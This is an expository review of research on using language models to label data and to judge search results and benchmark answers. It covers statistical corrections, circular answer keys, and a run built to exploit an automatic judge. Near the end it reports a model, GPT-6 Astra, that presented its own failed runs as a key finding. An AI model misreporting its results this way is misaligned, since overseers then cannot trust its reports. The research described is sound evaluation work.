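Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show in a simulation that a more accurate labeller can give a worse estimate of an effect. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the chance of an adverse event, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. A labeller that flipped 15% of the labels at random gave a coefficient of 0.62. Another labelled 93.6% of records correctly but missed 25% of the adverse events among patients who took the drug and only 1% among the rest. Its coefficient was 0.37, which makes the drug look safer than it is. A third, with 93.8% accuracy, missed events mostly among patients who had not taken the drug and gave a coefficient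 of 1.43.

### How often conclusions change in real studies

Yang and Wang also had eight open models relabel the texts from two published studies. One was a randomised trial of a reading programme for young children, in which trained raters had scored the pupils' essays and the programme's estimated effect was 0.44. With the models' scores, the estimated effect was still positive but smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The estimate closest to the original came from a model whose scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with the human ones, while the model with the highest correlation (0.73) gave a lower estimate.

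The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. The difference was 0.24 in the officials' favour with crowd workers' labels, but it had the opposite sign with labels from two of the eight models. The choice of labeller can therefore determine the study's result. The original finding could still be wrong, because crowd workers make mistakes too.

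Two studies can't show how common such reversals are. Joachim Baumann and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Model Hacking*, using 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had human labels. They turned the tasks into 2,361 hypotheses by splitting each dataset into two groups, for example texts by men and women, or texts with and without the word "economy", and asking whether a category was more common in one group. Eighteen models labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same significance test on the human labels and on the labels from every combination of model and prompt, using the human result as the reference.

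The paper's main finding is that labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for about half. Each figure is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference and one for those where they did.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
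| Real difference missed | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Real difference reversed | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall (first row averaged with the sum of the other two) | 31% | 50% | 53% |

By this measure, a very small model does barely better than random labels, though it makes different kinds of errors. Random labels rarely produce false findings because they carry no information.

The 26% in the first row is the most worrying number in the table, because a test at the 5% level would produce false positives only about 5% of the time if the model's mistakes were unrelated to the groups. Some of the excess may be real differences too small to detect with the human labels. But much of it is probably differential error, especially where the groups differ by a keyword, since the keyword can itself make the model more likely to assign a particular label.

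Treating the human-label result strictly as the reference inflates the error rates somewhat, because a p-value of 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with model labels counts as a false positive, although the two results are practically the same. False positives were most common, at close to 70%, where the human p-value was near 0.05. However, errors remained frequent far from the threshold, and the overall estimates changed little when Baumann and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

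High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. Labels with an F1 of 0.96 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time on one task, and labels with an F1 of 0.93 did so 50% of the time on another. Agreement among the human labellers did not predict the risk. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a statistically significant result in the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average, and only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the estimate from human labels.

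A researcher who wants a particular answer can do much worse than these averages by choosing among models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. For 68.3% of the real differences, some combination reversed the sign. These numbers reflect how many attempts the researcher gets as well as how bad the labels are. Testing 18 models with five prompts each gives 90 attempts, which would turn up at least one false positive 99% of the time if they were independent tests at the 5% level. The attempts here are far from independent because they all use the same texts. Still, if a paper reports only one attempt, its readers can't tell how many others there were.

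### Do newer models have the same problem?

The best models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and the closest test of later models is much smaller. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) gave two tasks to 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. The researchers knew that the right answer to both tasks was "no effect". They used 11 configurations, varying the prompt, the randomness and whether the model received items one at a time or in batches of ten.

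In one task, models had to classify each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were publicly available, as written by a person or an AI. In 23 of the 197 combinations that gave usable answers, the model attributed at least three reviews to AI. The worst result was 13, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it received the reviews in batches. None of the five newest models, which include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reached three under any configuration.

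In the other task, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, and the researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose it in at least 53% of cases, which happened in 44 of 184 combinations. But a labeller that guessed would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Only two combinations, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59%, the level at which a one-sided test would have rejected chance.

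The newest models look better on an easy null hypothesis, but this result doesn't establish a general improvement. It comes from two tasks with 100 items each and no groups to compare, so it can't reveal the differential errors that probably caused most of the false positives in the larger study.

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publicly commit to their prompts and analysis, then run them on the next suitable model released. This makes it harder to pick a prompt for its result, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. The false effects did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks. The procedure doesn't help when successive models make the same mistake.

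### Correcting a count with an audit sample

Removing errors that models share requires human labels. If people have labelled a random sample of the reports, the researcher can correct the count without estimating recall or specificity. The true average is always equal to the model's average plus the average difference between the correct labels and the model's. The first part is available for all $N$ reports, and the audit sample of $m$ reports provides an estimate of the second:

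$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audit}}\left(Y_i - \hat Y_i\right)$$

$\hat Y_i$ is the model's label for a report and $Y_i$ is the human label. Each is 1 for an incident and 0 for anything else. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, or PPI.

In the robot example, the model labels 9.25% of reports as incidents. If people audit 500 random reports and find 24 false incidents and 3 missed ones, the average difference between the human and model labels is (3 − 24)/500, or −4.2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 5.05%. When the audit sample is random, the estimate of this difference is unbiased whatever kind of mistakes the model makes.

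The Rogan–Gladen formula can use the same 500 reports to estimate recall and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has the smaller variance in large samples. Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the audit comes from an earlier year. If incidents double to 10% of reports while recall and specificity stay the same, the average difference from the old audit no longer applies, so PPI would give 9.25%, while Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 10%. If specificity has changed as well, both estimates are wrong and people need to label new reports.

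### Correcting comparisons and regressions

Correcting the gap between the two cities requires an audit sample from each. The average difference is about −4.25 points in the first city and −9 points in the second, and the rates are equal after both corrections. A single correction for the whole dataset would lower both rates by the same amount, so the false gap would remain.

Researchers often want a regression with several explanatory variables rather than two averages. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) extends the idea to regressions by correcting the data item by item. In its simplest form, a report that nobody audited keeps the model's label. An audited report gets

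$$\tilde Y_i = \hat Y_i + \frac{Y_i - \hat Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the report entered the audit. If people audit 5% of reports, each audited error stands for 20 like it. An audited false incident therefore gets the value 1 − 20 = −19, and an audited missed incident gets 20. These values make no sense for a single report, but their average and their relation to other variables are right, so the researcher can run the regression on them in place of the labels. The method allows people to audit some kinds of report more often than others, as long as they know the probabilities. DSL also usually replaces $\hat Y_i$ with a better prediction, which it learns from the audited items.

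*A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations that used numerical predictions from statistical models rather than labels from language models. In one setting, two explanatory variables were correlated, and the predictions mixed up their effects. The variable of interest had no effect, but an analysis that treated the predictions as real data found a significant one in every run. With PPI, the analysis found one in 5.1% of runs, about the intended false-positive rate.

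*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) extends the correction to tests based on ranks, which compare the order of scores instead of their averages. In its simulations, false positives stayed near the intended rate except when the audit sample was not random. All these methods share that weakness. If people audit only reports that look suspicious, without knowing the probability of choosing each one, the average difference in the audit is a poor guide to the difference in the other reports.

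### Why correction may not save any labour

The correction removes bias, but the audit sample adds uncertainty of its own. The variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - \hat Y)}{m}$$

The first term is tiny when there are 10,000 reports. Ignoring the model and averaging the 500 human labels would give a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/m$, so the model helps only if its errors vary less than the labels do. For a rare category, this roughly means that errors must be rarer than the category. In the example, incidents make up 5% of reports and the pipeline is wrong on 5.25%, so the 500 human labels alone give a slightly more precise estimate than combining them with the model's labels for the other 9,500 reports.

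| Method, with 500 audited reports | Standard error at 95% specificity | Standard error at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.97 points | 0.97 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.22 points | 0.65 points |
| PPI | 1.05 points | 0.58 points |
| Weighted PPI | 0.76 points | 0.54 points |

If specificity rises to 99%, the pipeline is wrong on only 1.45% of reports. To match PPI's 0.58 points with human labels alone, people would have to label about 1,400 reports instead of 500.

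The last row comes from a refinement, PPI++, that gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) writes it as

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{audit}}\right)$$

The estimate starts from the average of the human labels in the audit sample. If the model flagged a smaller share of reports in the audit than in the whole dataset, the audit probably contained too few incidents by chance, so the method raises the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of this adjustment. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI and a weight of 0 uses the human labels alone, so a well-chosen weight is at least as precise as either, at least in large samples. The best weight here is about 0.46, because only about half of the flagged reports are real incidents.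 With that weight, 500 audited reports give about the same precision as 820 would without a model.

The gains can be smaller on real data. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, used language models to predict how individual people had answered surveys. In a dataset with 68 questions, ordinary PPI did not reduce the variance for most of them, even though the model agreed with people fairly well on average. For 26 questions, the best weight for the model's answers was zero, meaning they were useless for reducing the variance. In a political survey, the best weight was zero for 40 of 133 questions. Across all questions, PPI++ reduced the mean squared error by only 3.6% in the first dataset and 1.5% in the second.

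Ye and Yoganarasimhan gained more by shifting human answers to the questions where the model was weak. If every human answer costs the same and all questions matter equally, the best number of answers for a question is proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after using the model's predictions. They predicted this variance from the wording of each question, using earlier surveys. Combined with PPI++, this allocation reduced the error by 11.4% and 10.5%, which still saves only one human answer in nine or ten. Labelling projects may do better, because predicting what a particular person thinks about gas stoves is harder than labelling a text the model is given, but a researcher would need a pilot audit to find out.

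### When the audit labels are also wrong

PPI and DSL treat the human labels in the audit as correct. If research assistants label the audit and use "incident" too readily, the correction produces a precise estimate of how they would have labeled all the cases, including their errors. Having an expert decide every audited case would solve this, but experts are expensive.

Chew and Williams instead correct twice. They use the coders' labels to correct the model's, then use an expert's decisions on a random part of the audit to correct the coders'. In a simplified version for the robot reports, suppose the coders find incidents in 6% of reports after the first correction. The expert reviews 100 of their reports and overturns a net one "incident" label, which lowers the estimate by another percentage point, to 5%. The full method works with regressions and uses both coders' labels and the model's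 score to predict what the expert would decide. Because the coders' labels serve only as predictors, it doesn't matter if they are biased or if the coders copy each other's mistakes.

The expert can spend most of her time on cases where the coders disagree, but she must also review some where they agree. Many projects adjudicate only the disagreements, so they can't use this correction.

In simulations with 50,000 items, of which coders labelled 10%, and in a test on Wikipedia comments, the double correction's confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When the coders' labels were informative, its typical error was 10% to 17% lower than that of an analysis that used only the expert's labels for the correction. The gain is modest because the estimate still depends on the expert's labels. The expert overturned one label in 100 but could easily have overturned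 none, which would have raised the estimate from 5% to 6%, or three, which would have lowered it to 3%.

### Storing probabilities instead of labels

A pipeline that stores only the label "incident" loses information about how confident the model was. Suppose the model flagged 925 reports, 500 with high confidence and 425 with low confidence, and that 430 of the first group but only 20 of the second are real incidents. A correction that treats the two groups separately predicts the unaudited reports much better. With 500 audited reports, the standard error could fall from 0.76 to about 0.54 points, the same gain as raising specificity to 99%.

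Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested this on news sentences, possible hate speech and reports of protests. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and an open Qwen model for the probability of every category, and took the most probable category as the ordinary label. The probabilities and the label in each comparison therefore came from the same answer. They then estimated how the categories varied between sources, platforms, years or regions, and compared the results with those from the full set of human labels.

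Using probabilities reduced the typical error in all nine comparisons, one for each pairing of model and dataset, under both kinds of correction. The reduction was 3.4% to 20.8% with simple PPI-style correction and 0.6% to 4.1% with DSL-style correction. The gain is smaller with DSL partly because it already uses the audit to estimate how reliable each label is. The figures for the protest reports, where people labelled 450 of 4,271 events, show how the methods compare. Each range covers the three models.

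| Typical error in percentage points | With single labels | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no correction | 3.4–4.0 | 3.5–4.1 |
| PPI-style correction | 5.2–5.4 | 4.4–4.5 |
| DSL-style correction | 4.3–4.4 | 4.1–4.3 |
| Human labels alone | 5.2 | 5.2 |

With single labels, the PPI-style correction was no better than human labels alone. Storing probabilities made the correction worthwhile here, though on hate speech it beat human labels alone with only one of the three models.

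The probabilities only have to distinguish clearer cases from less clear ones. They don't have to be accurate, because if a model gives 90% when it is right 60% of the time, the correction accounts for the difference. To some extent, they did distinguish these cases. Among news sentences that a model labelled as factual, those with a higher probability generally had more votes for "factual" from the five human annotators, but there was no such pattern for sentences labelled as a mixture of fact and opinion. Without any human correction, probabilities did better than single labels in only five of the nine comparisons, so they are not a substitute for an audit. Storing them takes very little space, though, and nobody can recover them later if the pipeline keeps only the label and the model has changed.

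### Does correction hide real effects?

The main objection to these methods is that they reduce false positives but miss more real effects. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, analyses that combined human and model labels without a correction produced false positives 30% to 38% of the time. Corrections brought this down to around the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best results on average, though about 20% of conclusions were still wrong.

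The robot example has the same problem. If people audit 250 reports in each city, the false gap of 4.75 points disappears, but the 95% interval for the corrected gap extends about 4.8 points in each direction, so a real difference of three points would usually go undetected.

The uncorrected analysis is a poor standard for judging how many effects a method misses, because a test that always reports a significant difference never misses one. This is only part of the answer, because Baumann and colleagues also varied the significance threshold and compared the methods at equal false positive rates. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone still did best.

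The small size of the datasets may explain some of that result. Several tasks had only 1,600 to 3,300 texts, so 1,000 human labels covered between a third and well over half of them, and a model could add little. By contrast, the robot example has 19 unaudited reports for each audited one. The models were also older. Wang and Li used newer models and a few hundred human labels, and found that DSL-style correction with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine comparisons, by 8% to 21%.

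Simulations by Salerno and colleagues support the same view when predictions are good. With 500 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones, human labels alone detected a real effect in 41% of runs, PPI in 66% and PPI++ in 72%, with false positive rates near 5% for all three. When the predictions mixed up two variables, ordinary PPI gave wider intervals than human labels alone, and PPI++ gave intervals about as wide as human labels alone. A corrected analysis therefore misses more effects than an uncorrected one, as it should, but with a suitable weight it needn't miss more than human labels alone would.

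Correction can make an estimate less accurate. In the first row of the table of protest reports, the uncorrected model labels had the smallest errors, without using any human labels. This can happen when the bias is small compared with the uncertainty that an audit adds. If specificity is 99% in the robot example, the uncorrected rate is 5.45% and its typical error is about 0.50 points, slightly less than the 0.54 of the weighted correction. The uncorrected count would then be the better choice for a single best guess at the number of incidents.

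The uncorrected count would be a bad choice for testing a hypothesis because its confidence interval is misleading. At 99% specificity, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about half the time, and less often as the dataset grows. The researcher also can't know that the bias is small without an audit, and an audit of 500 reports can't reliably distinguish a bias of 0.45 points from none.

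Researchers should choose their main estimate before they see any results. They could defend using the human labels alone, a corrected estimate or the raw model labels, but if they run all three and report the most interesting result, they have three chances at a false finding.

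## Training and scoring models on labels made by models

The corrections for counts adjust totals but don't change the labels on individual items. A model trained on those labels learns from each one, so labeling errors affect it directly, and some do much more damage than others.

### Why a classifier can be better than its training labels

Training teaches a classifier which label usually goes with a certain kind of text. Suppose a training set includes 1,000 stories about delivery robots that broke down near a hospital, and nobody was hurt. If the labelling model makes random errors on 20% of these, it labels 800 stories "no incident" and 200 "incident". The best prediction for another such story is still "no incident", so a classifier with enough of these examples can be right nearly every time, although a fifth of its training labels are wrong. But if the labelling model treats the word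 "hospital" as a sign of injury and labels 800 of the stories "incident", the classifier learns to do the same, and more stories labelled this way only increase its confidence in the wrong label.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split the classifier's expected error into two parts:

$$\text{error} \approx KL(P \parallel P_S) + E\left[KL(P_S \parallel \hat P)\right]$$

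$P$ stands for the true probabilities of the categories given a text, $P_S$ for the probabilities with which the labelling model assigns them, and $\hat P$ for those the classifier learns. $KL$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. More training texts bring the classifier closer to the labelling model, which shrinks the right-hand term, but they don't reduce the distance between the labelling model and the truth. Random errors add to that distance too, because they lower the probability of a certain "no incident" from 100% to 80%. The most probable category stays the same, so the classifier can still assign the right label, but its confidence will be too low.

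Averaging out random errors also takes many examples. In a rare category, false labels can outnumber correct ones, as they did in the count of robot incidents. A classifier trained on those labels would have difficulty learning what the real cases have in common.

### Two studies with different results

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, had language models label more than 48,000 examples for media bias and trained a classifier on the result. On the BABE and BASIL benchmarks, the classifier's performance was close to or better than that of one trained on human labels. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely predictions follow the reference labels, it also scored 5–9% higher than every language model that had labelled its training data. One would expect this gain if many of the language models'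 errors were close to random. The classifier still had weaknesses that appeared only in separate stress tests of its behaviour.

Lu and Smith got worse results. They trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on up to 5,000 texts from each of four datasets, using either the dataset's own labels or labels from a small Qwen2.5 model with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy, followed in brackets by F1 averaged over the categories.

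| Task | Dataset's own labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94% (0.94) | 93% (0.93) | 93% (0.93) |
| Product categories | 96% (0.96) | 66% (0.67) | 93% (0.93) |
| Political stance in manifestos | 84% (0.79) | 66% (0.42) | 72% (0.61) |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 91% (0.75) | 87% (0.65) | 84% (0.57) |

The model labels were about as good as the originals on film reviews, a balanced task with two categories. The 7B model's labels lowered F1 most on manifestos and tweets, where some categories are rare. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that the labelling model and the classifier both did badly on the rare categories. A larger labelling model improved results on products and manifestos but worsened them on tweets.

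The classifiers also became less consistent between training runs. Lu and Smith trained each one five times. With the original labels, 82% of the manifesto texts got the same prediction every time, compared with only 30% with the 7B model's labels. Even if such a classifier's accuracy is acceptable, training it again might produce quite different labels for individual texts.

One attempted repair replaced the labels the 7B model was least certain about with the originals. This did not raise accuracy on products, manifestos or tweets, perhaps because the model made many of the harmful errors with confidence. Another prompted the model several times with different examples and used the original label wherever its answers changed. This raised accuracy on manifestos from 72% to 82% and F1 on tweets from 0.57 to 0.74, close to the results with the original labels throughout. Part of that gain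 comes from having more of the original labels, and the repeated prompting reduces the savings.

The two studies differ in the task, the labelling models and the amount of data, so comparing them can't show which of these caused their results to differ. The Qwen models are small and date from 2024, and a current model would probably label product categories much better. But a better labeller makes systematic errors rarer without eliminating them, so a researcher still needs human labels for a sample of each category to find those that remain.

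### When the answer key has the same mistakes

Both Horych and colleagues and Lu and Smith could see these differences because their test labels did not come from the labelling model. If the same model had labelled the test set, a classifier that had learned the model's mistakes would have had them counted as correct.

Scoring a model against labels made by a related model is circular evaluation, and it can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a language model writes the answer key for 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. Model A is closely related to the model that wrote the key and tends to make the same mistakes. Model B is more accurate, but it can score lower than Model A because the key counts those shared mistakes as correct.

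| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 900 questions where the key is right | 820 | 840 |
| Right answers on the 100 questions where the key is wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Answers that repeat the key's mistake | 70 | 10 |
| True score | 83% | 92% |
| Score according to the key | 89% | 85% |

Model B loses 80 points for being right where the key is wrong, while model A gains 70 for being wrong in the same way. If $T$ is a model's true score, $r$ the share of questions on which it is right and the key is wrong, and $s$ the share on which it repeats the key's mistake, its measured score is

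$$S = T - r + s$$

A flawless model would score 90%, only one point more than model A, and the model that wrote the key would score 100%.

If the models' mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, the more accurate model still scores higher on average, though the gap shrinks. The order changes when $s - r$ differs between two models by more than their true scores do.

### Who should decide what is relevant?

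Search engine researchers have argued about this for longer than most. Many of them rely on the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run annually since 1991. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes how it works. Participants' systems search a fixed collection of documents, their highest-ranked results go into a pool, and the person who came up with the search topic decides which of these are relevant. The judging typically takes six contractors two to four weeks. The relevance judgements then serve as an answer key for both the participating systems and later ones.

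The order of the systems matters most here. To compare two answer keys, researchers rank the systems by each key and calculate Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.8 means that 10% of the pairs are in opposite orders.

In 1998, Ellen Voorhees of NIST found that people often disagreed about which documents were relevant, but that retrieval systems ranked in much the same order whoever judged. This gave some reason to think that errors in the labels hardly matter. Soboroff then labeled documents "relevant" by drawing them at random from the pool, and the best systems scored like the worst. Each document enters the pool once, but relevant documents had typically been retrieved by many more systems than irrelevant ones. Random labels therefore rewarded systems for finding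 what the others found, whereas the best systems had found documents that the others missed. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites a similar later result, that systematic errors by assessors can change the order of systems even when agreement on the labels is high.

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Guglielmo Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 redo the relevance judgements for a 2021 TREC task. The resulting ranking of search systems matched the ranking from human judgements with a tau of 0.86, but they still advised against replacing people. They warned of circularity, and considered two ways around it. The judging model might be too expensive to run as a search engine, or it might have information that the search systems lack.

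Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion using data from TREC's 2024 task on retrieval for chatbots. They compared human judgements with those of UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade each passage, and found a tau of 0.89 over 75 submitted rankings, or "runs". They concluded that UMBRELA's judgements could replace fully manual ones, and that having people help the model brought no obvious benefit.

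Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Part of the high tau comes from weak runs that any method would rank near the bottom. Among the 20 best runs, tau was only 0.51, with about a quarter of the pairs swapped. Researchers need these comparisons to show that a new method beats the best existing one. The drop is weaker evidence against the LLM labels than it looks, because good runs have similar scores, people judged only 27 queries, and two sets of human assessors might also have disagreed about the top 20. Clarke and Dietz don't report a tau between human assessors for comparison.

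Their stronger evidence comes from a run that Clarke's team had entered to exploit automatic judging. The team pooled documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ordered them mainly by the model's preferences. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's judgements and 28th under human judgements. Random error across 27 queries is unlikely to explain such a gap, especially for a run designed to produce one.

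They also simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to sort its final results. By human judgement, nearly everyone's results improved, so the model does know a lot about relevance. But once the systems contained the judge, its verdicts told them apart much less well:

| Runs compared | Tau between UMBRELA and people after re-sorting |
|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.44 |
| Top 10 | 0.38 |
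| Top 5 | −0.40 |

Seven of the ten pairs among the top five were in the opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's judgements and between 0.68 and 0.72 with human ones. The simulation is an extreme case, because the systems were scored on exactly the labels they had used. A developer who uses a different model or prompt would gain less. But developers can move towards this case without bad intent, because any team that finds a language model improves its search results has a good reason to build one in.

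### Is the answer key a ceiling?

Soboroff objects more generally that judging whether a document is relevant is the same task as searching for relevant documents, so an answer key made by a model is just the output of another search system. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) applies this idea by using programs built to sort search results as judges. One of them, monoT5, agreed with TREC's assessors at a kappa of 0.25 to 0.43 over five years of data, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for UMBRELA.

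No system can score higher than the key. If a new system finds a relevant document that the key lists as irrelevant, that correct result is scored as an error. Soboroff infers that a key written by a language model can measure only systems that are worse than the state of the art at the time, and that the next, better model will look worse than the old one.

This conclusion goes too far, although the ceiling is real. Answer keys made by people have a ceiling too, as Soboroff acknowledges, and they can still be used to rank systems. Every system except the labelling model and those that copy it scores below 100% on a flawed key, including a better model. Whether the better model ranks below an older one depends on how many of the key's mistakes the older one shares. The argument is therefore strongest where search systems and answer keys use the same models, which Soboroff says is already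 the case.

A human key differs from a model's more in its source than in its accuracy. The assessor thought up the topic and so has some authority to say what counts as a useful answer, while a model's label is a prediction of the assessor's decision, even when it is very accurate. Clarke and Dietz similarly argue that only people can determine whether a document is useful to people.

Soboroff allows some exceptions. A model may write the answer key if it has information that the systems under test lack, for example from training on human judgements for the same topics. It may also check an assessor's work for mistakes, or produce noisy training data where nobody needs a rigorous test.

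### Newer evidence on search

By 2026, many researchers had adopted model judgements anyway, mostly because they cost less. *Still Fresh?* (2026), which studies how search benchmarks age, uses Cohere's Command A model to decide whether a document supports at least one of the facts needed for an answer. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (October 2026) says research so far has found that model and human judgements rank systems similarly but differ on individual documents.

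How similar the rankings are depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, found that model judges marked too many documents as relevant. Their judgements were usable for comparing systems by two measures that emphasise the top of the list, nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents in higher positions, and MRR, which depends on the position of the first relevant document. They were inadequate for precision and recall over the first ten results. This makes sense if the documents wrongly marked as relevant are spread through the list, because precision gives each of the first ten results equal weight. The paper suggests using model judgements as a stable baseline when a project could otherwise afford only one human annotator.

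Human and model labels can also be combined. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) uses judgements from both crowd workers and a model for 150 searches of Enron's emails. To guard against circularity, the paper does not use the judging model to rank documents. It also tests RankLlama, a ranker built on the same underlying model as the judge, and reports that RankLlama did not come first. This rules out favouritism large enough to put RankLlama first, but the judge could still have raised it several places.

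These newer results are consistent with Clarke and Dietz. Model judgements seem good enough to separate strong search systems from weak ones, but much less reliable for picking the best of several strong ones, particularly if some of those systems contain a model like the judge.

### A defence of a model-written answer key

In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) defend at length their use of a model-written answer key. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote the benchmark's 57,750 questions, which cover nine fields of engineering, and their reference answers. Seven models answered about a tenth of the questions. Three other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, scored each answer from 1 to 5, given the question and the reference answer. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with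 4.30. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, 2.96.

The most important of the defence's four parts is that the benchmark measures relative performance, and that errors in the reference answers "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings." This requires $s - r$ in the formula above to be the same for every model. There is no reason to expect that, because a stronger model will be right more often where the reference is wrong, and a model from the same family as GPT-5 Mini will probably repeat more of its mistakes.

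Mistakes in the reference answers matter more when the gap between two models' scores is small. If a judge gives 5 to an answer that repeats the reference's mistake and 1 to a correct answer, the model that repeats the mistake gains up to 4 points over the other on that question. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.17 points, and such errors could explain the whole lead if GPT-5 repeated the reference's mistake and Claude answered correctly on a little over 4% of questions. To explain the gap between DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, the references would have to be wrong on about a third of the questions. The division into strong and weak models is therefore probably sound, but which model ranks first is uncertain.

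Naser and colleagues also argue that the model that wrote the questions, the models that answered them and the judges "share no training pipeline". But OpenAI made GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the questions, GPT-5, which ranked first, and GPT-4.1 Mini, which was one of the judges. It also made GPT-5.1, which checked the quality of a random 10% of the dataset. The three judges ranked the models in the same order, which is some evidence against a judge favouring its own company. Comparing the judges can't reveal an advantage that comes from the reference answers, because all three used the same ones. Even models from unrelated companies often make the same mistakes.

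That also weakens the argument from agreement. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of questions. Naser and colleagues infer that the references for those questions are factually sound, because a wrong reference would have led at least one of the three to give a different answer and lose points. This reasoning holds for mistakes peculiar to GPT-5 Mini but not for misconceptions that all these models picked up from similar training data. The agreement also offers no support for the references for the other 31.2% of questions.

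The last part of the defence underestimates how many reference answers could be invented or false. Naser and colleagues put the upper bound at 1.7%, the share of questions on which the three leading models scored 3 or lower. But a wrong reference doesn't produce a low score when the models repeat its mistake. If 5% of the references were wrong and the leading models repeated the mistake in two thirds of those cases, only the remaining third, about 1.7% of all questions, would show up as low scores. The true share could also be below 1.7%, because some of the low scores may come from hard questions with correct references.

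Engineers could settle much of this with an audit. If they checked 300 randomly chosen references and found no errors, the error rate would very likely be below about 1%. Fewer than 100 questions (1.7%) had low scores, so the engineers could check all of those too. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts review a sample.

GPT-5 Mini wrote the answers to both the 45,415 training examples and the 5,343 test examples in the benchmark's public release. A model trained on the first set may score higher on the second partly because it has learned GPT-5 Mini's mistakes.

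### Judges that prefer their own work

Sometimes there is no answer key, and a model judges answers directly. If the model also wrote some of the answers, it may rate those higher. That isn't a bias if those answers are better, so a test for self-preference needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on that model's judgments.

The research group Epoch AI judges models' work by the standard it expects of its own employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met this standard on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from an earlier round in which a model misjudged its own results. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding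 about the models it was testing. A judge with the same misunderstanding would have given it credit for the discovery. However, this is a single case from a round of 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

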